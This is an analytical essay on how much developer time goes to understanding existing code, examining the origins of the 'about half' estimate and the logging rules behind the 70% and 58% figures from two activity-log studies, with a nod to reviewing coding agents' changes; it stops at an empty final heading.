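# How Much of Developers' Time Goes into Understanding Existing Code, and What That Means for Reviewing AI Agents' Changes

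## What program comprehension is and where the estimate of one half came from

Program comprehension is learning about a software system by studying its code, its documents and its behaviour when it runs. Developers do it before they fix a fault, add a feature or approve someone else's change. Since the late 1970s, writers on software engineering have estimated that it takes about half of a developer's time. Two later studies logged developers' activity at their computers and produced higher estimates. *I Know What You Did Last Summer* (Minelli, Mocci and Lanza, 2015) reported about 70%, and *Measuring program comprehension* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2018) reported 58%. These estimates have a new use now that coding agents (AI systems that read, edit and run code over many steps to complete a task) produce changes that a person may have to judge without having read the surrounding code.

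Suppose a developer has to stop a billing program from charging a late fee when the due date falls on a public holiday. The edit may take only three lines, but the developer first has to find where the program calculates the fee, which may be in two places, one for the monthly run and one for corrected bills. The developer also has to check any other code that relies on the same date calculation, and work out why someone wrote it that way. It might be an oversight, or the result of a dispute with a regulator that nobody wrote down.

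Developers can usually work out where code lives and what depends on it by reading patiently, but the reason behind the code is harder to find. For *Understanding Large-Scale Software*, Levy (2018) interviewed 11 experienced developers, architects and managers. One described a level of understanding made up of "all sorts of implicit and explicit assumptions that whoever wrote the function had". Levy concludes that a reader cannot reconstruct these assumptions from the code and has to get them from the original author or a document that records the intent. Developers do still change code without this kind of knowledge. Another interviewee described parts of a system that nobody knows very well any more, where people can still fix bugs.

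Along the way, the developer builds a mental model, an internal picture of what a program does and how its parts connect. Rugaber (1995), in *Program Comprehension*, treats it as the person's current understanding, which they keep updating as they read. Much of this happens in a development environment (IDE), the program in which developers read, edit, run and debug code. In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change before the project accepts it. The reviewer typically starts from a diff, which shows the lines that the change adds and removes. For the late fee change, the diff would show three lines. If the author missed the second place where the program computes the fee, the diff would not show that place.

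Researchers have studied program comprehension for about fifty years without agreeing on what it is. According to Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, most experiments define it implicitly as whatever their tasks measure, and the few studies that compare common measures mostly find that they do not correlate with each other. Wyrich defines comprehension as both the act of inferring what code means and the degree to which the person succeeds. A study of working time can only capture the act, because it counts an hour the same way whether the developer ends up with a correct mental model or confused.

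### Reading only what seems relevant

There are two broad ways to understand a program before changing it. In systematic comprehension, the developer traces how data and control pass between the program's parts, and starts editing only after understanding the whole in detail. In as-needed comprehension, the developer looks for the parts that seem relevant to the task and studies only those. In the 1980s, Littman and colleagues observed programmers using each approach. According to Wyrich, the systematic readers learned both what each part does and how the parts interact when the program runs, and they were more successful at modifying it.

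Koenemann and Robertson (1991), in *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension*, found that none of the programmers they studied read the whole program. They had 12 programmers, with 4 to 15 years of experience, each make one change to a Pascal program that formats text. The program had 636 lines without comments, with a short main part and 39 procedures and functions (named blocks of code that each do one job). The changes included adding boldface, centring headers and footers, and altering a default footer. Participants asked for one piece of code or documentation at a time and thought aloud, so the experimenters learned the order of the requests and the reasons for them.

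On average, participants opened about a fifth of the procedures, which held less than a third of the program's lines. One participant opened a tenth, and none studied more than about half. Participants left much of the rest unopened because they never noticed it, not because they decided to skip it. On average, they never came across 24% of the procedures, even as a name in something else they were reading. Koenemann and Robertson regard that figure as a lower bound, since people who skim also miss names that are in front of them.

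The participants decided what to read by guessing from names and from how a text formatter ought to behave, and then read enough to check the guess. One saw a procedure called putfoot and predicted that there would be a puthead, because "you like to believe other programmers are rational". The participants paid the closest attention to the code they had to edit. They paid attention to code that interacted with it only if they noticed the interaction and thought it mattered, and they used charts and the main program mostly to find their way around. In the whole experiment, participants intensively traced the execution of a piece of code by hand to understand it only twice.

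The participants generally performed well this way, taking 28 minutes on average, but they missed some interactions between distant parts of the program. Koenemann and Robertson think the participants would have noticed most of these immediately if the experiment had allowed them to run their modified programs.

Koenemann and Robertson attribute the difference from Littman's result to program size. Their 636-line program was significantly larger than Littman's, and as programs grow, reading all of the code in depth takes too much effort. This explanation seems right, and it applies much more strongly to working systems, which are far larger still. Levy assumes that no single person can understand hundreds of thousands of lines the way an expert understands one function.

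The one-piece-at-a-time procedure may have lowered the numbers somewhat. Participants said afterwards that they had worked as they normally do, but they also reported that switching between two pieces of information was burdensome, which presumably made them look at fewer. A fifth is probably too low for someone who has several windows open and a search box. Only a much larger distortion could explain why none of the twelve tried to read the program as a whole.

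A program therefore has no fixed comprehension time, because the time depends on the task and on where the developer decides to stop reading. If developers in the field behave anything like these twelve, the published figures measure time spent gaining a partial understanding, by people who could usually run their edit afterwards to see whether it worked.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

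Call the time that a study classifies as comprehension *C*, and all the time that the study counts *T*. The comprehension share is *C*/*T*.

Every published figure depends on what the researchers counted in *C*, what they counted in *T*, and whom they studied, but people constantly forget this when they quote the results. If a developer spends six hours reading and searching during a ten-hour repair, the share is 60% of the repair but only 15% of a forty-hour week that includes meetings, email and other projects. Researchers also have to decide whether *C* includes searching for a file, running the program to see what happens, reading a web page about an error message, or sitting still in front of the screen. The choice of people matters too, because a developer who wrote the module last month and one who joined last week will not need the same *C* for the same task.

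### Where "about half" came from

Later papers tend to cite the same three works for the claim that comprehension takes half of a developer's time. The first is a 1979 textbook by Zelkowitz, Shaw and Gannon, *Principles of Software Engineering and Design*. Minelli and colleagues report its estimate as more than half of the time spent on maintenance, which is work on software already in use. The second is Fjeldstad and Hamlen's IBM survey, also from 1979. The third is T. A. Corbi's 1989 article in the *IBM Systems Journal* on program understanding as a challenge for the 1990s. The Program Transformation Wiki's entry *Program Understanding* gives Corbi's figure as up to 50% of the maintenance effort.

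It is a little odd to cite "up to 50%" and "more than half" side by side for the same number, since the first is a maximum and the second is a minimum. Both are shares of maintenance work, though.

The IBM survey is the only one of the three that later authors quote with separate results for different kinds of work. Rugaber gives them as 47% of the time spent on enhancement tasks and 62% of the time spent on correction tasks, and other papers repeat these figures. *T* is the time programmers spent on the tasks, excluding their other work that week. *C* includes time spent with the documentation, looking through the code, and working out what the requested change involves. Some of that last activity is understanding what the user has asked for, before the programmer considers the program. The higher figure for corrections makes sense because a programmer has to find a fault before fixing it,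 and the fix may be one line.

Fjeldstad and Hamlen presented *Application Program Maintenance Study: Report to Our Respondents* at a meeting of GUIDE, an association of IBM customers. Rugaber notes in *Program Comprehension for Reverse Engineering* that a tutorial volume on software maintenance later reprinted it. The title is the best clue to how they got their data. Because the report is addressed to respondents, the percentages most likely rest on what maintenance staff or their managers said about their time, rather than on observation or logs. People can be quite wrong about how they divide their day, in either direction, and two-digit percentages make their answers look more exact than they are.

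It is possible to check whether 47% and 62% really amount to "half". That depends on the mix of enhancements and corrections, and a survey from the same period supplies one. Lientz and Swanson surveyed 487 companies in 1978, and EDP Analyzer's *Easing the Software Maintenance Burden* (1981) summarises what they found: about 20% of maintenance effort went on corrections, 25% on adapting programs to changes in their data or surroundings, and 55% on improvements of various kinds. If everything except the corrections counts as enhancement, the average is

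0.20 × 62% + 0.80 × 47% = 50%.

So as a statement about maintenance in business data processing around 1980, "about half" is a fair summary of what the survey's respondents reported.

The estimate of one half became misleading when people began repeating it without the word "maintenance". Glamorous Toolkit's *Developers spend most of their time figuring systems out* collects statements of the claim over four decades, and quotes Victor Basili as writing in 1997 that "50% of effort is spent in reading the code". That version narrows comprehension to reading code and broadens maintenance time to effort in general. Even Minelli and colleagues, who are critical of the older evidence, cite Fjeldstad and Hamlen for the claim that comprehension takes half of developers' time, without saying that this was time spent on maintenance tasks.

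Converting half of maintenance into a share of all work requires knowing how much of that work is maintenance. Minelli and colleagues take a range of 55 to 95% of a system's total cost from an article published in 2000 and multiply it by one half, which gives roughly 30 to 50% for comprehension (27.5 to 47.5% before rounding). The top of that range assumes that nearly all software work is maintenance. The companies in Lientz and Swanson's study devoted 45% of their systems and programming resources to maintenance, which would make comprehension during maintenance about 22% of the total. The Shape of Code's *Average maintenance/development cost ratio is less than one* (2017) calls it folklore that maintaining an application costs more than developing it did. The post cites data on IBM mainframe software. If the ratio in its title holds generally, maintenance is less than half of the combined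 cost, and comprehension during maintenance is less than a quarter.

It is better to treat 22% as a minimum than as the true figure for all work, because it leaves out the time developers spend reading code, both other people's and their own, while building something new. Comprehension would take up half of all work only if it took up half of new development as well. That could easily be true, but the figures people quote from the three classic sources are all about maintenance, so they don't show it.

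By the 1990s the claim had become common knowledge. *Strategies for Studying Maintenance*, a 1996 workshop paper, calls it "well known" that understanding code takes up a high percentage of an engineer's time, but says in the next sentence that not enough is known about exactly how maintainers spend their time.

Minelli and colleagues call the evidence for the estimate of one half mainly anecdotal. This is a bit harsh on the IBM survey, which did ask people and separate two kinds of task, but it is fair to how later authors have used the survey. Xia and colleagues object that most of the earlier studies took place in controlled settings or had few participants, and looked only at what happens inside the development environment, although developers also learn about a program elsewhere. This objection fits later laboratory work better than a questionnaire from 1979. Both groups wanted records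 of actual work instead of estimates, and collected them from developers' computers.

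## How activity logs are turned into comprehension time

Activity logs can't record understanding directly, so Minelli and colleagues and Xia and colleagues used fixed rules to calculate comprehension time from developers' keyboard and mouse activity. Both teams grouped the logged events into short bursts, labeled each burst, counted the pauses between bursts as comprehension, and left out long periods without activity. Xia and colleagues took most of their rules from Minelli and colleagues' earlier study, so agreement between the two results supports the rules less than it would if the teams had worked independently.

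### From events to sprees

DFlow, the tool Minelli and colleagues built, runs inside Pharo, a development environment for the Smalltalk programming language. The developer switches it on at the start of a session and off at the end. It records the time, to the millisecond, of every keystroke, mouse movement, scroll and click, and of every window opening, closing, moving or changing size. Because it runs inside Pharo, it also records what these actions achieve, such as opening a method (Smalltalk's term for a function), starting a search, saving an edit or stepping through a running program. It records when the mouse leaves the Pharo window and when it returns, but not what the developer does in between.

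ActivitySpace, the tool that Xia and colleagues used, works at the level of the Windows operating system, so it covers web browsers and document editors as well as the development environments Eclipse and Visual Studio. For each event it stores the program's name and the window's title, and for each click it also queries Windows for the screen element that the developer clicked on. It covers more programs than DFlow but in less detail. DFlow records that a developer opened a particular method, while ActivitySpace records only that they clicked on an item in a panel called "Project Explorer". The researchers discard events from programs that are not on their list, which typically take up less than 2% of the time.

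A keystroke has no duration, so the next step is to group events into sprees. A spree is a run of keyboard or mouse events in which each gap is shorter than the reaction time, which both groups set at one second. A developer who types a line of code produces dozens of keystrokes a fraction of a second apart, and they all go into one spree. DFlow also ends a spree when the developer moves to another window or clearly completes an action, such as saving a method. ActivitySpace splits the log by application and panel, then applies the one-second rule within each piece. In the DFlow data, about five million events reduce to 174,366 sprees.

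The one-second figure is based on the psychological refractory period, the delay in people's response to a second stimulus while they are still processing a first. Minelli and colleagues give its range as 0.15 to 1.5 seconds and settle on one second as a compromise. This seems a sensible way to separate the rhythm of typing from a real pause. But it only helps decide when a pause has begun, and is not evidence of what the person does for the next twenty seconds.

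### Labelling the sprees

DFlow labels a spree mostly by what it achieved. Selecting a class or running a search counts as navigation, and typing into a method counts as editing. Examining the state of a running program counts as understanding, the study's term for comprehension. So does moving the mouse without clicking, which Minelli and colleagues call mouse drifting. They watched screen recordings of several sessions and saw that developers often moved the pointer along the code as they read it. DFlow also has a category for moving and resizing windows and another for time spent outside the environment.

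ActivitySpace has less information about each action, so it needs more rules. It applies them roughly in this order:

1. If the panel gives the answer, use it. Activity in the console, where a program prints its output, is comprehension. Activity in the file tree, a search box, a browser's address bar or a search engine's results is navigation.
2. If the spree contains only mouse movement and scrolling with the wheel, it is comprehension.
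3. If more than half of the labelled events are ordinary keystrokes, the spree is editing.
4. Otherwise, count the navigation events and the comprehension events. The spree is navigation if there are more of the former, and comprehension if there are not.

For the last rule, clicking on a scroll bar and using the shortcut that opens a search box count as navigation. Clicking in the text of a file and using the shortcut that runs the next line in the debugger count as comprehension.

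Some of these choices are arbitrary. Scrolling through a file with the mouse wheel counts as comprehension, but doing the same thing by clicking on the scroll bar counts as navigation. Comprehension in the browser is also a broad category. Xia and colleagues filter out news, shopping, games and similar sites by looking for keywords in page titles, but they keep email, on the grounds that developers have to understand the bug reports and proposals that arrive in it. That is fair for bug reports, but it also counts time spent reading emails that have nothing to do with software.

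### Pauses and idle thresholds

Both tools also count any pause between sprees as comprehension if it lasts more than one second and less than five minutes. The reasoning is that a developer who stops typing is reflecting on the code they have just written and planning what to do next. Even if this is right, planning is not quite the same as understanding existing code. A pause looks much the same whether a developer is trying to understand an old function, working out how to write a new one, or waiting for a test to finish.

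The two tools treat pauses of more than five minutes differently. DFlow ends the session and excludes the pause from both comprehension time and total time. ActivitySpace excludes a pause from both only if it lasts more than an hour, as a long meeting might. It excludes pauses of between five minutes and an hour from comprehension time but keeps them in the total, because Xia and colleagues regard a developer who takes a short break or chats with a colleague as still at work.

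If a developer reads a difficult file for six minutes without touching the mouse or keyboard, neither tool counts any of that time as comprehension. DFlow ignores it, and ActivitySpace counts it as other work, which lowers comprehension's share of working time. If the developer moves the mouse after three minutes, both tools count nearly all six minutes as comprehension.

Xia and colleagues base the five-minute limit on their own observations and interviews. Research on students provides some independent support. Hart, Warren and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate Estimation of Time-on-Task While Programming*, periodically asked students during programming assignments whether they were working on them. In at least one setting, treating students as off task after five minutes of inactivity gave a reasonable estimate. But students who are on task may be planning new code or looking up a deadline,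 so this supports the five-minute limit more for measuring working time than for measuring comprehension.

The one-hour threshold seems to be a matter of judgement. In *Inference of development activities from interaction with uninstrumented applications* (2018), Bao, Xing and colleagues used the same tool at one of the same companies but stopped counting working time after 30 minutes without activity.

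### The rules applied to one minute

Consider a minute in which a developer works entirely inside the development environment.

| What the developer does | Seconds | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Types a line of code | 8 | Editing |
| Pauses | 12 | Comprehension |
| Clicks through the file tree | 5 | Navigation |
| Pauses | 20 | Comprehension |
| Moves the mouse without clicking | 5 | Comprehension |
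| Pauses | 10 | Comprehension |

The pauses add up to 42 seconds and the mouse movement adds 5, so comprehension is 47 seconds out of 60, or 78%. Both tools would give this result.

Now suppose that the developer spent the 20-second pause looking at a phone. The log is exactly the same, so the tools still report 78%. The true comprehension time is 27 seconds, which is 45% of the minute. (Someone who thinks the phone should not count as work at all would take the 20 seconds out of the total as well, and get 27 out of 40, or 68%.)

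DFlow can also undercount comprehension. If the developer spends those 20 seconds reading documentation in a web browser, DFlow counts them as time outside the environment and reports 45% comprehension, although the developer spent 78% of the minute on it. ActivitySpace avoids this error because it logs the browser.

### How much rests on the pause rule

In the example, pauses account for 42 of the 47 seconds of comprehension. Their share is even larger in the real data. Minelli and colleagues report that developers spent an average of 69.9% of their time on understanding, of which 65.5 percentage points were pauses, 3.5 were mouse drifting and 0.9 were examining running programs. So for about 94% of the time they classify as understanding, the developer did nothing that DFlow could record.

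It is easy to work out what this means for the result. Let *p* be the fraction of pause time that developers spent on something other than comprehension. If everything else stays the same, the comprehension share is

69.9% − *p* × 65.5%.

The published figure of about 70% is based on the assumption that *p* is zero. The share falls to 63% if *p* is 10%, 50% if *p* is 30%, and 37% if *p* is 50%. The old estimate that the study was meant to check was also 50%.

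The study shows that developers spend about two thirds of their logged time with their hands still and only about 5% of it editing. The paper concludes, light-heartedly, that "the motionless staring at the screen is thus legitimized", but its rules count motionless staring as understanding from the start, so the data cannot show that it is.

A large *p* is more plausible if the pauses are short. The study logged 197 hours, so if one pause followed each of the 174,366 sprees, the average pause would be a little under three seconds. Some sprees end because the developer changes windows without pausing, so the real average must be higher, but a typical pause probably still lasts seconds, not minutes. A developer who stops for three seconds after typing a line is very likely thinking about the program, since that leaves little time to do anything else, such as check a phone.

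A few long pauses can account for much of the time without this showing in the average. One pause of four minutes counts as much as eighty pauses of three seconds. Minelli and colleagues do not report how the pause time divides between short and long pauses. That breakdown is probably the most useful thing anyone could add from the existing logs. If nearly all of the time came from pauses of less than ten seconds, the phone objection would be much weaker.

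Minelli and colleagues raise the phone objection themselves and admit that counting pauses as understanding is an assumption. They reply that there is also an opposite error, because DFlow doesn't count time spent reading documentation and other material outside the environment as understanding. They believe the two errors roughly cancel out.

They might, but the second error is limited, because time outside the environment is only 7.9% of the total. Even if developers spent all of it reading about the program, it would add 7.9 points, enough to offset a *p* of at most 12%. (Longer absences do not change this much, because DFlow also drops gaps of more than five minutes from the total.) The paper's results also treat this 7.9% as interruptions by email, messages and social networks, and the paper concludes that developers face too many of them. That conflicts with the reply, because time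 spent on social networks cannot also be unlogged reading.

Mocci, one of the three, later returned to the problem with Di Rosa and D'Ambros. They propose Ferax, a platform for analysing developers' activity, and warn that studies without data from outside the development environment may misclassify development time. Their examples are a developer who consults documentation and one who discusses the task with colleagues in a chat program, both of whom are still working on the task.

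Pauses may also reflect difficulty. In *Pausing While Programming*, Shrestha, Leinonen and colleagues (2022) found that students who paused more often tended to do worse in their programming course. This held for pauses of every length. The students may have been confused, distracted or slow to decide what to type.

### Changing the reaction time

Both groups checked whether the choice of one second matters. Minelli and colleagues say that trying the whole range from 0.15 to 1.5 seconds did not affect their findings, but give no figures. Xia and colleagues print theirs:

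| Reaction time | Comprehension | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 61.05% | 17.01% |
| 0.8 s | 59.15% | 21.38% |
| 1.0 s | 58.87% | 24.83% |
| 1.2 s | 56.78% | 25.85% |
| 1.5 s | 53.03% | 31.28% |

Raising the reaction time lowers measured comprehension time, because short gaps that used to count as pauses now count as part of sprees. Much of the time no longer counted as comprehension goes to navigation, which nearly doubles. For example, a developer clicking through a file tree may stop for just over a second at each file, and the chosen reaction time determines whether those stops count as comprehension or navigation.

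The row for one second gives 58.87%, but it should match the main result of 57.62%. Its figures for navigation and editing are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for one of its seven projects, so this looks like a copying error. The discrepancy does not affect the trend.

Xia and colleagues correctly conclude that comprehension takes more than half of the time at every setting. However, the test changes only the lower limit for a pause, so every row still counts all pauses between 1.5 seconds and five minutes as comprehension. In the one-minute example, where the shortest pause lasts 10 seconds, the share would be 78% at every setting, whether or not the developer was on the phone. Neither paper runs a more informative test, which would lower the upper limit from five minutes to two minutes, then one minute, then 30 seconds, and report the share each time.

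### The check on two developers

Xia and colleagues also compared ActivitySpace with developers' own accounts of their work. They recorded the screens of two developers for four hours each while ActivitySpace was running. Afterwards the developers watched the recordings with the researchers, described what they had been doing, and sorted it into comprehension, navigation, editing and other activities.

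The totals from ActivitySpace and the manual labels differ by no more than 0.23 percentage points in any category, which the researchers regard as acceptable accuracy. Comprehension takes up 58.26% of the first developer's time according to ActivitySpace and 58.31% according to the manual labels. For the second developer, the figures are 62.38% and 62.30%.

This is suspiciously good for a set of rules that treats the mouse wheel and the scroll bar differently, and the way the check worked probably explains it. The log contained 4,483 sprees. According to the paper, the developers gave new labels to the 1,394 that ActivitySpace had called comprehension. If they did not go through the others, they had no chance to find reading that the tool had labelled as navigation or editing. (They must have changed at least a few, because the first developer's comprehension share went up slightly, and removing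 sprees from a category cannot do that.)

More importantly, the paper describes checking the sprees but not the pauses between them. If the researchers added the same pause time to both sets of figures, most of the comprehension time was identical in both from the start, and the totals would have matched closely even if developers had spent half of their pauses looking at their phones. The screen recordings could not have shown how developers spent the pauses, because the screen is motionless whether someone is reading it or looking at a phone.

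### Why matching totals are not enough

Even a complete check of the totals could miss mistakes in the labels. Suppose a tool labels 100 minutes as comprehension, but 40 of them were editing. If it also labels 40 minutes of comprehension as navigation, its comprehension total is correct, even though 40% of the minutes it labeled as comprehension were editing.

Bao and colleagues, a group that includes most of the researchers behind the 58% study, used ActivitySpace to log a week of work by ten professional developers. Two of the researchers labelled about 50,000 actions by hand as coding, debugging, testing, navigation, web browsing or documentation. They then compared each label with the one assigned by a set of simple rules. Across all test rounds, the rules labelled 18,339 actions as debugging and the researchers labelled 18,686. These totals differ by less than 2%, but only 11,676 (64%)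 of the rules' debugging labels matched the researchers' labels.

The rules labelled 57.8% of the actions correctly. A statistical model that also used the neighbouring actions reached 72.8%. Context helps because the same action can belong to different activities. Copying code from a web page is part of coding when it happens during a long stretch of coding, but part of reading the web when it happens between two tutorials. The human labels were also imperfect. Before the two labellers discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

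These rules were wrong about two times in five. They are the same kind of rule as those used in the study behind the 58% figure, and they were applied to the same kind of log. But the specific rules and categories differ, so the 57.8% is not an estimate of that study's accuracy.

Wrong labels distort an average over all developers only if the errors don't cancel out. They distort comparisons between groups more easily, because the errors have to cancel out to the same degree in each group. Bao and colleagues found that the accuracy of their rules ranged from 39% for one developer to 74% for another, depending largely on the kind of work each did. If experienced developers do a different mix of work from beginners, some of the difference between their comprehension shares could come from the labels, and two developers are too few to rule this out.

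### Finding out what developers do in a pause

The obvious remedy is to collect a second kind of data alongside the log. Minelli and colleagues planned, as future work, to compare their categories with direct observation, for instance by having developers think aloud. Eye tracking is another option, and *Combining heavy-tailed keystroke dynamics with eye tracking reveals temporal flexibility* provides a recent model for using it with a log.

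Participants in this 2026 study typed answers to open-ended physics problems while an eye tracker below the screen recorded where they were looking. The researchers measured the pauses between keystrokes and marked out areas of the screen to match the typing with the gaze.

With developers, the same eye-tracking set-up would distinguish pauses spent moving between two functions from pauses spent looking away from the screen, which would catch most phone use. It still couldn't show for certain whether a developer was trying to understand the code, because people can look away to think about it, or look at it while thinking about something else. Eye trackers are also harder to use over weeks of ordinary work, and Minelli and colleagues point out that logging is less invasive.

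A cheaper method is sampled self-report, in which a small program would interrupt developers at random moments during pauses and ask what they were doing. This gives a direct estimate of *p*. The program has to sample moments rather than pauses, so that a four-minute pause is eighty times as likely to be sampled as a three-second one. With 400 answers, or about 22 from each of the 18 developers in the DFlow study, an estimate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points, or about 3 points on the comprehension share. The real margin would be somewhat larger, because answers from the same person tend to be alike.

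Prompts interrupt the thinking they are meant to measure, and a developer who has left the desk will not answer, so researchers have to decide how to interpret a missing answer. Hart and colleagues changed how they prompted students because an earlier study had similar complications. The method has been useful enough that Hart, Warren and Edwards (2025), in *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days*, treat a keystroke model of engagement as the objective measure and test people's memory of how long they worked against it. Researchers would learn more about the 70% figure from a few hundred answers from professional developers about what they were doing in their pauses than from several thousand more hours of logs.

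## What the two main logging studies found

Applied to real logs, these rules gave a comprehension share of about 70% for a group of Smalltalk programmers and 58% for developers at two Chinese outsourcing firms. The two studies measured rather different things, although people tend to quote the figures as the ends of a range. The 58% also includes much less code reading than most people who cite it assume.

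### Eighteen Pharo programmers

Minelli and colleagues recruited 18 people through the Pharo developers' mailing list: nine PhD students, two master's students and seven professionals. The participants worked on their own projects rather than set tasks. They produced 738 sessions, which averaged 16 minutes and totaled 197 hours.

After understanding, the largest share of their time was the 13.8% they spent handling the interface, mostly moving and resizing windows.

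Three PhD students supplied 170 of the 197 hours of data (86%), and one of them supplied 89 hours. The seven professionals supplied 19 hours in total, and five participants logged less than 20 minutes each.

The share of time spent on comprehension ranges from 40% for one developer to 94% for another, but both extremes come from very little data. The 40% is based on eight minutes of work, and the 94% on a single session of just under two hours that consisted almost entirely of pauses. Among the six developers who logged more than four hours, the range is 53% to 79%. Even the two largest contributors differ by more than 20 points. The largest spent 75% of the time on comprehension, while the second-largest, who logged 52 hours, spent 53% on comprehension and 29% on handling the interface.

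The published average gives every session equal weight, so the largest contributor makes up 55% of it. This matters less than one might expect. Recalculating from the figures for each developer gives about 68% if every hour counts equally and 69% if every developer does. The figure for the seven professionals alone is 71%. Without the largest contributor, the average falls to 64%, mainly because the developer with the 53% share then dominates. The large number of students therefore does not seem to have inflated the result, though 19 hours of professional work is a small sample. The pause rule is a bigger worry, because it supplies most of the comprehension time for nearly everyone in the study.

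Minelli and colleagues also report that developers spent more time on understanding in sessions where they left the Pharo window more often, with a correlation of 0.63 across 704 sessions. They take this as a reason not to interrupt people who are programming. That may be good advice, but the correlation is between the number of exits and the number of minutes spent on understanding, and a longer session will usually have more of both even if the exits do no harm.

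Xia and colleagues say this dataset covers 700 working hours. The correct figure is 197, and they probably confused the hours with the sessions. Their own study therefore covers about 16 times as many hours as the earlier one, rather than the four or five times their figure implies.

### Seventy-eight developers at two outsourcing firms

The two firms, Insigma Global Service and Hengtian, together employed about 1,250 developers. Xia and colleagues could not log anyone who worked at a client's site or on a project with strict security rules, which left about 830. ActivitySpace runs only on Windows, so they also excluded developers who used other operating systems, which left 625 on 25 projects. They then excluded eight projects written mainly in languages other than Java and C#, eight that were close to completion and two that had just begun. They emailed all 410 developers on the remaining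 seven projects, and 83 agreed to two weeks of logging.

It is hard to know how the one in five who agreed to this differ from those who did not. The exclusions are easier to interpret. The sample has no secret or on-site work and nobody working in Linux, where developers at these firms said they use the command line frequently. (ActivitySpace does not record command-line tools.)

The researchers also removed five of the 83 participants. Four had logged less than five hours because of meetings, travel or a move to a client's site. The fifth had logged 96 hours, and explained that they were new to the project and working long days to learn it. Removing an outlier is reasonable when estimating a typical average, but it is unfortunate here because this participant's situation was probably the closest in the study to that of a person facing code they have never read.

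The remaining 78 developers logged 3,148 hours, or about 40 hours each over ten working days. (The numbers of participants per project add up to 79, as do the numbers behind the statistical tests, but one person more or less makes no difference to the averages.) The two studies divide the time as follows:

| | Minelli and colleagues | Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 69.85% | 57.62% |
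| Navigation | 3.56% | 23.96% |
| Editing | 4.90% | 5.02% |
| Handling the interface | 13.81% | no such category |
| Outside the environment | 7.88% | no such category |
| Other | no such category | 13.40% |

Both studies put editing at about 5%. This is reassuring, since typing is the activity that the tools can recognise with the least guesswork.

The average share of time spent on comprehension ranges from 52% to 64% across the seven projects. The averages for the two firms are almost identical, at 57.5% and 57.7%, and Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that the result is likely to hold at other companies. This is weak evidence, because both firms are outsourcing companies in China and the same researchers chose participants in the same way at each.

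Developers on Java projects spent 63% of their time understanding code, against 54% on C# projects. The Java projects used more third-party libraries (14 to 25 each, against 2 to 6), which gives developers more to understand. All ten interviewed participants also thought the development environments played a major part, and the six who had used both found it easier to search and navigate in Visual Studio than in Eclipse. But with only seven projects, the effect of the language is difficult to separate from other factors. Two of the four Java projects were already in maintenance, and they had the two highest shares in the study. The other two, at 59% and 53%, were similar to the C# projects.

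### Where the 58% takes place

Xia and colleagues also report which kinds of programs developers were using during their comprehension time. Most papers that cite the 58% figure omit this breakdown, although it changes what the figure means.

| Program | Share of all working time | Share of comprehension time | Range across projects (share of working time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development environment | 19.95% | 35% | 9–37% |
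| Web browser | 27.26% | 47% | 24–36% |
| Document editor | 10.38% | 18% | 1–17% |

So developers spent only about a fifth of their working time on comprehension in the development environment, where they normally read the project's code. The researchers also count two other activities as work in that environment: opening a code file in a text editor, and viewing pages from a web application that the developer is running locally to debug it.

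The 20% includes time spent reading a program's output and pausing to think while writing new code, so not all of it is spent reading existing code. But some of the browser time does go into understanding the project's code. One interviewee described pasting code they could not understand into Bing, and guessed that the browser accounted for half of their comprehension time, close to the measured 47%.

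The researchers sorted a random 3,000 of the 20,678 web pages in their data by what developers used them for. Searching for solutions to technical problems accounted for 42.8% of the pages, and testing or debugging the team's own web application for 24.3%. Project and company management systems made up 14.2%, learning 8.5%, email and forums 6.5%, and entertainment and other unrelated sites 3.7%.

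These are shares of pages, not of minutes. If they are roughly right for minutes too, testing and debugging took about 6.6 of the 27.3 points of browser time. Adding the development environment and the documents gives

20.0% + 6.6% + 10.4% = 37%

of working time for understanding the project itself, meaning its code, its behaviour and its documents. This may be a little high, since the researchers had already moved some of the debugging pages into the development environment. The other 21% or so went mostly on more general questions. One developer, for example, searched for how to connect to a database from Java, and had to rewrite the query twice before finding a useful answer.

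The 58% is therefore a reasonable figure for the time developers spend finding out everything they need to know to do their work, but a poor one for the time they spend reading code. Later papers regularly use it for reading code. *Understanding Code Understandability Improvements in Code Reviews* (2024) cites 58% to 70% as the time developers spend understanding source code. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) gives 52% to 70% for "understanding existing source code before modifying it", although the logs don't establish that the understanding came before the modifying. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) gives 52% to 70% as a share of maintenance and evolution time. That doesn't fit the 58%, because four of the seven projects used to calculate the 58% were still in their first development phase.

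Wyrich reports the split but gives 20%, 27% and 10% as shares of comprehension time instead of working time. That cannot be right, because the three add up to only 57%, which would leave 43% of comprehension time unaccounted for.

The split also makes it hard to tell whether the two studies agree. The Pharo study's 70% is a share of the time in sessions inside a development environment. The matching figure for the Chinese developers would be the share of their time in the environment spent on comprehension, but Xia and colleagues don't report it because they don't divide navigation and editing by program. Excluding breaks, it would be 41% if all the navigation and editing took place in the environment, and 80% if all the editing did but none of the navigation. The Pharo figure lies within that range, but so would most plausible results.

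### Whether navigation should count

Xia and colleagues separate navigation from comprehension and invite readers who disagree to add the two together. The combined figure is 81.6% for their study and 73.4% for the Pharo study. The published estimates therefore range from 58% to 82%, depending on the study and whether navigation counts as comprehension. The Pharo study has the higher figure without navigation, and Xia and colleagues' study has the higher figure with it.

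The gap between 4% and 24% for navigation probably comes more from the tools than from the developers, since ActivitySpace counts more kinds of activity as navigation than DFlow does.

Xia and colleagues define program comprehension to include exploring and searching a system's files, but they also say that developers comprehend nothing during the quick clicks of navigation, which is the argument for leaving navigation out. Some navigation does involve comprehension, but not all of it. A developer who clicks through six files to find where the program calculates a late fee learns something from the five that don't contain it, while one who returns to a file they had open a minute ago learns nothing new.

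Whether to count navigation seems to depend on the question. An estimate of how long people spend reading and thinking should exclude it. Most navigation should count, however, when estimating how long it takes to learn what one needs to know about an unfamiliar program, because people have to find the relevant code before they can read it. For the development environment alone, the share of working time ranges from 20% without navigation to 44% if all the recorded navigation took place there. The true figure must be below 44%, because some of the navigation was in browsers.

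Papers do not always separate understanding code from navigating it. Both teams cite a figure of 35% from a laboratory study by Ko and colleagues. Xia and colleagues present it as the time spent understanding programs, while Minelli and colleagues present it as the time spent navigating code to understand it. *Evolving with AI* (2026) describes the 70% from the Pharo study as covering "reading, navigating, and reviewing source code", although the Pharo study counts navigation separately.

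### Why some sessions take so long

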